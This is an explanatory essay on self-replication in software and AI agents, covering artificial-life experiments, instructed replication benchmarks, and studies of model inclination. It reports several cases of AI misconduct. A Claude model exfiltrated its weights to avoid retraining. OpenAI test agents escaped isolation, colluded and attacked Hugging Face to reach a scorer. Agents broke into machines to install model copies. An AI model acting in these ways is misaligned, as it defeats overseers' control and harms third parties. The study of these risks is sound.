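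In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and split it back into two. The instructions could change or copy bytes in either half, so programs could rewrite themselves and each other. The researchers set no task and gave no score, and the number of programs never changed.

The researchers ran this experiment 1,000 times. In 40 per cent of the runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. One typical replicator was a short loop that copied a byte from its own half to the other half, moved to the next byte and repeated. It overwrote whatever was in the other half, so two copies went back into the soup. If every copy made another in each epoch, 17 doublings would fill the soup.

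The team then tested whether random mutation was the sole cause of the takeovers. Mutation normally changed bytes at a rate of 0.024 per cent, but replicators took over about as often with it switched off. When the researchers also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered the soup, replicators took over in roughly 50 per cent of runs.

Some replicators might also have been present by chance from the beginning. To test this, the team ran 1,000 new soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for an existing replicator to spread, and replicators took over in three. The number of soups that started with a replicator is higher, because other programs can destroy a replicator before it spreads. When the researchers planted a hand-written replicator, it took over only 22 per cent of the time. Adjusting for this, perhaps 14 soups in 1,000 started with a replicator,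 far fewer than the 400 in which replicators eventually took over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arose because programs modified themselves and each other.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers revised part of this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) had developed a test that could recognise a replicator before it spread. The test runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and repeats this five times to see whether the program survives largely intact. The researchers counted how many programs they had to check, on average, before they found a replicator, both in a soup and among programs generated at random.

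| Source of the programs | Average number checked before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| A soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

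The byte 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so this value can set the reading and writing positions one program apart.

Random generation can therefore find replicators faster than a soup does if researchers choose favourable proportions. But a program on its own has no neighbour to overwrite, so replicators can take over only if programs interact. Knierim and colleagues changed the explanation of how copying begins, but neither their explanation nor the earlier one involves a goal.

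In another experiment from the same month, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) combined copying with useful work. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different formula to calculate. A program that calculated its formula correctly got more chances to run alongside another program, but the system never copied anything for it.

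Copying and correct calculation both evolved within a million epochs. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of formulas solved fell as they spread. More compact replicators then displaced them. These used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for calculation. Mutations also damaged the compact replicators less often, so they still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the advantage for solving formulas.

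In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during the test. Cicala and colleagues had penalised programs for taking many steps to calculate an answer. One storage location always started at zero outside the test, but usually held another number during it. Some programs evolved to stop early when the number was not zero. They still gave correct answers, so this was not cheating. But although these programs were far too simple to know that anyone was checking them, they had evolved to fit the way people checked, like the barnyard grass that came to resemble rice.

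### Survival in place of reward

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment with small neural networks, which are closer to modern AI. The basic version had a row of 32 cells, each with room for one network that played a game or controlled a simulated robot. At each time step, the system had a fixed probability of copying a network, with random changes, into a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. The system deleted any network that failed at its task. It did not score the networks, so a network could improve its chances of being copied only by lasting longer.

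In one game, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its descendants soon filled the row, and then copying stopped because no cell became free. This took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

In the video game Pong, the system deleted a network as soon as its opponent scored. Networks evolved to hold the paddle where the computer opponent always returned the ball, so the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, shooting the last alien ended the game and deleted the network. Networks evolved to shoot every alien but one and dodge its fire. When Schmidgall and Hays changed the rules of Pong so that a network also had to score regularly to survive, networks evolved to score.

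The network in Space Invaders had no representation of its own deletion, although an observer might easily say that it wanted to stay alive. Its behavior evolved because networks that shot the last alien left fewer copies. The experiment is consistent with Zador and LeCun's view that a survival instinct comes from natural selection. But it also suggests that a machine could acquire something with the same effect in minutes, if anyone exposed it to selection. The experiment provides no evidence about whether networks would evolve to copy themselves, because the researchers built the copying in.

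### Worlds made for copying

In all these experiments, the researchers made copying easy. A 140-gigabyte file of model weights is about two billion times the size of a 64-byte program. The experimental system also runs every program in a soup automatically, whereas a copy of a large model needs expensive chips to run. Tierra's reaper deletes old and faulty programs, but nobody there is searching for unauthorised copies.

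The programs also rely on machinery they don't copy. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the soup in *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out the programs' instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts systems of this kind with the designs of the mathematician John von Neumann, in which the replicating pattern contains the machinery that builds the copy. The programs in these experiments spread, though none would meet Hawkins's strict definition of self-replication.

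Ray ran his programs on a simulated computer partly for safety, because evolving programs on real machines might be hard to eradicate. He also thought that ordinary machine code was too "brittle", meaning that almost any random change would break a program. The Z80 experiments weaken this second point, although the simulated Z80 made programs less likely to break by redirecting any attempt to use memory outside the two programs back inside them. Neural networks are less brittle than most code. Engineers routinely round a model's weights to save memory, and the model usually keeps working. The file size and hardware cost of large models are therefore better reasons than brittleness to doubt that they would evolve as these programs did.

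These experiments include several clear examples of copying that arose and spread without a motive, and one is enough to refute the claim that this cannot happen. They are a poor guide to how likely it is among AI systems, because the rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the experiments. For example, in a version of the programming language Forth, replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. A single byte can copy itself in that language, and about 512 of 131,072 random programs will begin with that byte.

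By contrast, no replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread readily. The shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular program is 1 in 256²⁵, or less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other programs of that length might also copy themselves, which improves the odds, but evidently not enough for one to appear in these runs.

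Even within BFF, Knierim and colleagues made the search about 300 times shorter just by changing which bytes they drew. Nobody knows which of these settings, if any, resembles the conditions in which AI systems run. The researchers also adjusted their worlds to find ones in which copying would begin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, for instance, needed a different version of Forth for each of two memory arrangements.

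Researchers call this field artificial life. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) quotes a bold prediction from the field's early years that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. Thirty years later, according to the review, the field still works mainly in simulation and makes more modest predictions. The early forecast could still come true, since fifty years have not yet passed.

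## Laboratory tests of language models

The self-copying programs in these experiments could do little else. A language model can do many things, so researchers can tell it to copy a model and see whether it succeeds. Success shows that it has the ability, but is not evidence that it would try without being told. Most published tests measure ability, and tests of inclination are fewer and harder to interpret.

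### Copying on instruction

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released RepliBench, a set of tasks that divides self-replication into parts. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists its four areas as obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, setting the model up on a computer and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, where a task counted as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked.

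That standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its attempts has a slightly better than even chance of at least one success in ten. AISI also scored the tasks separately, whereas a model must complete all of them to produce a working copy. A model that managed each of four stages 70 per cent of the time would get through all four only 24 per cent of the time.

Other researchers had tested longer sequences. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself to a second computer in 70 per cent of attempts, but the experimenters had given it direct access to that computer.

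Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed that help. They gave an agent one prompt, which told it to get into a second computer, copy a model there and start it. The agent had to transfer the weights, the software that runs them, and the tools and instructions that turn a model into an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The team reported these results for the first machine:

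| Model that did the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
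| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Leaving out the refusals makes some models look more dangerous than they were. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15 per cent of all its runs, including refusals. Even so, there was a large improvement between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Opus 4 found the files it was supposed to copy in 35 of its 36 runs but transferred them in only 8. Opus 4.6 transferred them every time it found them, and usually got the copy working.

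Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights on their own computers, where the agents could not reach them. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures its skill at installing another company's model, which the researchers had told it to install.

### A copied instruction

In another experiment, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada with a single prompt. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

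Each agent also sent the original prompt to the copy it had made, so the copy had the same instruction as its parent and carried it out in the same way. Without a prompt, the copy would have waited for a request, as Boudry says language models do. Those who argue that machines have no reason to reproduce usually make an exception for a machine that somebody has given that aim. In this experiment, one person gave the aim once and the agents passed it on, so the exception could also cover copies that no person had instructed directly.

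A single chain doesn't show that copying would continue. If each copy of Qwen3.6-27B tried one new machine and succeeded a third of the time, copying would soon stop. The population would grow only if each copy tried more than three machines. In tests of longer chains with the larger Qwen3.5 model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first machine to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

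Real machines would also be harder targets. The researchers gave their test machines a known weakness, none of the usual defences and the expensive chips that a large model needs, and they told the agent where to look. Air and colleagues think finding poorly protected machines with such chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

An agent could rent computers instead, but it would need a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, describes both as serious obstacles. The models tested on RepliBench had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying might be more likely in an environment already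 built to run powerful models. An agent at an AI company would find the chips and software ready for use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their formal rules on self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped this trigger. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. A company may reasonably decide that other abilities are better warning signs, but under the new rules a jump like the one from 6 to 81 per cent need not, by itself, delay a model's release.

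### Television boxes and eight simulated devices

If a model could run on household electronics, there would be far more machines it could copy itself to. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of a hundred words would take more than five minutes. The researchers installed the model themselves, so the test showed only that such hardware can run a fairly capable model.

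A separate test of copying used an isolated network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, got a working model onto all eight devices in four of five trials and onto seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the study. With so few trials, the true rate of complete success could be anywhere from about 30 to 99 per cent.

GLM-5.2 was not copying itself either. It installed a model with 8 billion weights, and it is not one of the small models that Zhou and Freeman think could run on such devices. In a further test, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B got Llama3.1-8B running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. That skill is useful for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar machines, but Qwen3.5-9B was also installing a different model rather than copying itself.

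The researchers made it trivial to get onto the simulated devices, so they call their result an upper bound on success in the real world, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) also quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on household devices would be slow, with a doubling time of days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would still become about a thousand in a month if nothing stopped it. Even a large network would have modest computing power, however. Criminals have already assembled a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them television boxes. The researchers estimate, as reported by 华尔街见闻, that a network of that size could do about as much work as 40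 H100 chips, a type common in data centres.

### Notes for the next generation

Zhou and Freeman also let agents leave notes for their successors about the installation problems they had met. According to 华尔街见闻, these notes raised the installation success rate from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent.

That difference could determine whether a population grows or shrinks. If each copy tries to install two more and nothing else goes wrong, a copy without notes leaves 0.9 copies on average, so a hundred copies would shrink to about 35 after ten generations. At the best rate with notes, each copy leaves 1.68 on average, and a hundred would grow to nearly 18,000 over the same period.

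The notes could be a form of heredity, because a copy that starts with its parent's notes will tend to share its parent's skill at installation.

Selection would also require different lines of copies to build up different notes, and lines with better notes to leave more copies. Anthropic's result, as reported, shows that notes help, but not that one line displaces another. Agents might read the notes of unrelated agents, much as bacteria pick up one another's genes.

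Notes matter more because exact copies of a model's weights have no variation for selection to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do.

Hintze also built language models that reproduce imperfectly. He trained a tiny network, with about 1.2 million weights, solely to produce one 1,791-byte text. The text was a computer program that, when run, created a new network and trained it on the same text. The new network then produced the text, and any error it made was a mutation.

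Hintze followed one family for three generations and took 20 offspring texts from each parent. In the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. None of the altered texts produced a working descendant, because almost any change to a program breaks it. Hintze then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one descendant the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

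A language model can pass on mutations as well as copy itself. These networks had no wish to reproduce in any ordinary sense, since they could only recite their own recipe when prompted. The method is impractical for a large model, which would have to teach its offspring everything it knew. Hintze tried a version of this with a real but very small Qwen model. It took billions of tokens and days of computing, and still passed on only part of the parent's knowledge.

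### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. They forecast that such models would match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, repeats the forecast but doesn't mention that the tests were simplified.

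The deadline had not arrived by November 2026, so the forecast is still open. How close small models are depends on the test. In Palisade's experiments in May, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, completed the whole sequence in a third of the runs it did not refuse. Its task was easier in some ways, because it was installing itself on a powerful server and could hand the second half of the work to a helper agent with a fresh memory.

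Hintze's study gives some indirect evidence. He asked models to write a program like his self-copying text. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven smaller open-weight models, one of them Qwen3.6-27B again. None of the eighteen models that he ran on his own computers succeeded. These had up to 30 billion weights, and he had compressed them to save memory, as anyone would have to on a cheap device. Writing such a program is a different task from Anthropic's, so these failures don't refute the forecast, but they do suggest that a model with few enough weights can still lose the necessary skill when it is compressed to fit on the hardware.

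Small models may match GLM-5.2 on time, but the test leaves out most of what makes it hard to get onto a device. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* therefore adds that broad autonomous spread is not imminent.

### When nobody asks for a copy

In all these tests of ability, somebody told the model to make copies. AISI has also tested whether models copy themselves when they have the opportunity but haven't been asked to. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, although success on its measures of the ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This is some of the best evidence that models don't automatically become more inclined to copy themselves as they become more able to. It can't rule out rare attempts, because an agent that made none in 300 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 1 per cent.

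Models have tried to copy themselves in some other tests. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested did so under operational pressure, with access to software that manages a cluster of computers. Starting extra copies of a program is a normal use of that software, so an agent trying to keep a service running might do it as part of the job. They also cite a 2024 study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them.

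Refusals are also evidence about inclination. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests refused 62 per cent of the time with the first machine, never with the second and 78 per cent of the time with the third. Its refusals also depended on how the researchers described the purpose of the task. When Qwen models refused, they often objected to unauthorised access, so their refusals are weak evidence about whether they would object to copying. Refusals that vary this much with the circumstances are not much of a safeguard, but the pattern doesn't look like a settled wish to reproduce either.

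### Reproduction in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for inclination more directly. They had language models control simulated creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. A creature used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, gained 50 when it reached a food source, and died if its energy ran out. It could also share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

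The researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt explained the rules without telling the creatures to survive or have offspring. At each step, it showed a model its creature's energy, surroundings, parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings" before it chose an action.

For the main test of reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami switched off sharing and killing and supplied plenty of food. They used only GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population was expensive to run. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few agents died. Most reproduced when they had little more than the minimum energy, while some saved up much more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects "intrinsic reproductive drives".

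The evidence is too weak for that. The prompt said that a creature could reproduce and listed "reproduce" as one of six actions, along with moving in four directions and staying put. An agent that chose at random would pick it on one turn in six. Once it had enough energy, it would have a 42 per cent chance of reproducing within three turns and an 84 per cent chance within ten. Most births would then happen near the minimum energy and some would come much later, which is roughly the pattern the researchers observed. They compared the creatures' movements with a random walk but reported no similar comparison for births.

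GPT-4o-mini was probably better at finding food than an agent choosing at random, but competent play is not evidence of a drive. Most people playing a board game in which pieces can multiply will multiply them, because they assume the option is there for a reason.

The researchers also found that the variance in how much energy creatures had when they reproduced rose steeply with the average. Ecologists see this pattern, called Taylor's law, in animal populations. Stock-market trading follows it too, so the pattern is not a sign of life.

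### Fighting and poison

Masumori and Ikegami's other experiments concern survival, but they help in judging why the creatures reproduced. In one, two creatures stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o killed its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials, and both Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

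The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's rate of killing fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro killed just as often as before. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change to mean that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, which it set aside once survival was only a game. But the added sentence may instead have changed the kind of story the model was continuing.

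The samples are also very small. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials in each condition, so GPT-4o's rate fell from five kills in six trials to one in six. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, the prompt told a creature to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the way was safe, but did so in only a third of trials when the treasure lay beyond poison that would kill the creature soon after it stepped in. Three other models also complied a third of the time when there was poison, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

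A model that held back may have valued its creature's life above the task. Or it may have kept the creature alive for the sake of the task, as Omohundro's chess robot would, because a dead creature can't collect treasure. The prompt didn't specify whether a creature could reach the treasure before the poison killed it. Masumori and Ikegami mention other tests in which researchers reported models resisting shutdown, and those results are similarly hard to interpret.

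### Drives learned from text

Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival behaviour from human writing. People write constantly about staying alive, finding food and protecting their families, and evolution shaped much of the thinking in that writing. To predict what comes next in a story about a starving man, a network has to learn what starving people do.

If so, natural selection could influence machines indirectly. It gave people their drives, people wrote about what they wanted, and the models learned from that writing. A model could then act somewhat like an animal that wants food or fears death, even though it does not eat and did not evolve. Zador and LeCun would be right that AI systems did not go through natural selection, but that would not settle how those systems behave.

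For example, one simulated creature had 343 units of energy, more than twice what reproduction required, but chose to stay where it was. In its notes for the creature, the model wrote of "colony viability" and "potential future reproduction", although the prompt hadn't mentioned a colony. The model seems to have continued in the style of ecologists and strategy-game players, who write about this sort of situation.

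It is less clear that training on human writing would lead a model to try to copy itself. People who write about wanting children mention love, family names and company in old age, and few of these reasons apply to a model. People also write about not wanting children, and a model trained on all this can express either view, depending on the prompt and its later training. The many stories about computers that escape from their makers are a closer example of copying.

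An AI's attempt to copy itself could be mere imitation, as Boudry thinks an AI's declaration of love is. This is not very reassuring, because a copy made in imitation of a story would run as well as any other, whereas a declaration of love that nobody feels is only words.

### How to tell a wish from an imitation

If an agent copies itself without being told to, it may be imitating human text, misreading its instructions, pursuing a task that copies would help with, or acting on a stable preference for having copies. A single observation usually fits several of these explanations. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the conditions and seeing when the copying stops.

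| Explanation | Change that should make copying rare |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Keep the same rules but remove words such as "die", "offspring" and "reproduce" |
| Ambiguous instructions | State the goal clearly and explain that copying is not part of it |
| Pursuit of the task | Arrange the task so that copies don't help |
| A stable preference for copies | None of these changes alone |

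In the simulated world, the researchers could have called reproduction "action 6" and described only its effects on the grid. They could also have given the creatures a task that reproduction would hinder, such as collecting as much energy as possible. If GPT-4o-mini had still spent 150 units on each new creature, the case for a reproductive drive would be much stronger.

Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given a chance, the model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. The low control rate is evidence against a general wish for copies. The model apparently copied itself to protect something else, which is the instrumental motive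 that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. It could also have been acting out a familiar story about an AI that flees its makers. Claude 3 Opus is now an old model, and its successors may behave differently.

Air and colleagues think that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. They expect that to change as companies train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish. That motivation would also be instrumental, so a test for a wish to reproduce would have to rule it out, along with any wish to survive.

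Such a test might give an agent ordinary work and a way to copy its weights that is never mentioned. The operators would keep the original running whatever happened, so it would not need a backup, and copies would slow the work down. If the agent made copies anyway, the researchers could offer it a choice between its own weights and those of an equally capable model that was cheaper to run. An agent that wanted more workers should take the cheaper model, as the chess robot should buy a cheaper chess program, whereas one that wanted to reproduce should pay extra for its own weights, however the researchers worded the prompt.

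## Observations of software in the world

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls the conditions, so observers have to work out afterwards why a program copied itself or why somebody copied it. They have many cases to study, because self-copying programs have been spreading across computer networks for about forty years.

### The Morris worm

A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released the first one to spread widely across the internet on 2 November 1988. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024), it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours. Both numbers are rough, since nobody then knew exactly how large the internet was.

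Morris wrote his worm to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He didn't want it to slow anyone's computer down, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy and, if so, normally left it alone. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making a machine answer "yes" every time, so Morris had it ignore one "yes" in seven. At that rate, an infected machine that received 70 further visits would collect about ten extra copies. He badly underestimated how often the visits would come, and many machines became too slow to use.

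The extra copies didn't help Morris, whose demonstration needed only one per machine, and the worm had no goal that copies could serve. An agent that copied itself for a purpose, like the one with the interrupted task, would have had a reason to stop making copies.

### Why most worms don't evolve

Computer worms spread very well but rarely evolve, because their copies are too accurate. Network software checks data for errors and resends damaged pieces. If an error gets through, it usually breaks the program, as it did in Hintze's self-copying texts. Ray had to add mutations to Tierra deliberately.

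Some malicious programs encrypt their code with a new key each time they copy themselves, so that antivirus software can't recognise them by a fixed pattern. But every copy decrypts to the same program, and its offspring get new keys. A copy whose key happened to help it evade a scanner would not pass on that advantage, so this variation doesn't meet Lewontin's condition of heredity.

Computer worms usually improve because people improve them. The first version of a worm called Code Red, in July 2001, started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine, so all its copies tried the same list of addresses. About a week later, a version without this mistake appeared and infected some 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. A programmer had corrected the mistake, although the infection counts alone would look like a fitter mutant taking over.

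In the 1990s, Microsoft Word sometimes damaged a virus while copying it from one document to another, and some of the damaged versions still spread. Accidental, heritable variation can therefore occur in ordinary software, though it is rare.

### Copies that people make

Language models have multiplied far more than the Morris worm did, nearly always because people copied them. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. That September, Alibaba reported more than 600 million downloads of its Qwen models and said developers had made over 170,000 new models from them, or about one for every 3,500 downloads.

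Both companies counted downloads, not working copies. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and many people download a model, try it once and forget it. The counts also miss copies that people share privately.

The derivatives are more interesting than the downloads because they vary. A developer may train a published model further on legal documents, blend it with another model, or compress it to fit on a laptop. Each derivative keeps most of what its parent learned, and some attract far more users than others. Lewontin's conditions therefore hold reasonably well, but a person makes the decision at every step, usually for an ordinary reason such as wanting a cheaper chatbot. Being small enough for a laptop helps a model spread, just as large beaks helped the finches of Daphne Major.

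### GPT-4o and the people who missed it

People also become attached to models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users grew fond of its warm and often flattering manner. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, despite more protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

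So being liked by a devoted minority kept the model in service for about six more months but did not prevent its withdrawal. The protests may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-5, which OpenAI made warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In effect, engineers carried a popular trait over to another model without copying any weights.

Users' approval can also shape a model during training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version praised people so indiscriminately that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said the ratings had probably weakened other training signals that limited flattery.

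All of this could happen without GPT-4o wishing to survive, because its manner made people want to keep it, as a puppy's does. OpenAI still made the decision each time, and it rejected the most flattering version even though users' ratings had helped produce it. This is a breeder scenario in which customers can put pressure on the breeder.

### Agents that had to earn their offspring

The founders of Spore.fun set out to make AI agents reproduce. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) connects the project to a disappointment in artificial life research, which is that closed worlds such as Tierra and Avida typically produce a burst of novelty and then level off. Some researchers think that evolution will keep producing new things only in an open system, one that constantly exchanges information or energy with its surroundings. Spore.fun put its agents into the cryptocurrency market, which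 is an open system.

Phala, the company that supplied the servers, describes the rules. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token through the website Pump.fun. If the token reached a valuation of $500,000, the agent could have offspring, which inherited its traits with some mutations. Agents that failed had to destroy themselves. The agents ran in a sealed part of the processor, designed so that even the machine's owner could not tamper with them.

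A token's valuation is an odd measure of fitness. Pump.fun normally creates a billion tokens at a time, so together they are worth $500,000 on paper once the price of each reaches a twentieth of a US cent. The most recent buyers set that price, and an agent that tried to sell a large holding would drive it down. An agent could qualify because speculators found it amusing, or because breeding AI agents was briefly in fashion.

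The people who bought tokens were continually deciding which agents could reproduce, although Phala advertises evolution "without human intervention". Few of them can have been thinking about the next generation, so this was close to Darwin's "unconscious selection".

The threshold also limits growth. If one agent in twenty reached it, each successful agent would need twenty offspring to keep the population steady. Hu and Rong's work is a case study without a comparison group, so it would be hard to tell whether a successful line of agents had inherited something useful or had simply launched its tokens in a rising market.

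Spore.fun's agents used Eliza, a toolkit in which a text file describes an agent's character and a separate language model generates the agent's text. Offspring could therefore inherit a description without any copying of weights, much as agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market inherited prompts.

Spore.fun's designers gave its agents the aim of reproducing, so people who argue that machines have no reason to reproduce can fairly treat it as an exception. But the rules would have worked without that aim, because an agent that ignored offspring and just posted entertaining messages would still have qualified to reproduce if its token rose far enough.

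EigenCloud's *Sovra* describes a related project aimed at survival, an agent that is meant to own its assets and pay for its own computing with income from merchandise and art auctions. Its creator wants it to keep running even if he leaves. Another source of income is to open only once the agent earns more than it spends, so self-sufficiency was evidently still a goal when he wrote the plan. An agent that supports itself does not necessarily reproduce, but it would have solved one problem of replicating outside the laboratory, which is how to pay for a second computer.

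### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to exchange messages or attack the company.

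The best evidence about their aims is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. These included the agents' *chain of thought*, the text that a model produces while it works out what to do. For 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time, an AI system listed every reason it could find:

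| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

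About 60 per cent of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent acted mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart.

The agents cared about the scorer because many of them had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to calculate the flag without breaking in, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed.

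OpenAI's accounts put more emphasis on solutions, and its first statement described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test (OpenAI, 2026). METR's account seems more precise, since many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

Figures in OpenAI's technical report, published in August, support this. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. If an agent had a general urge to break into things, its behaviour should have depended less on whether its own task was possible.

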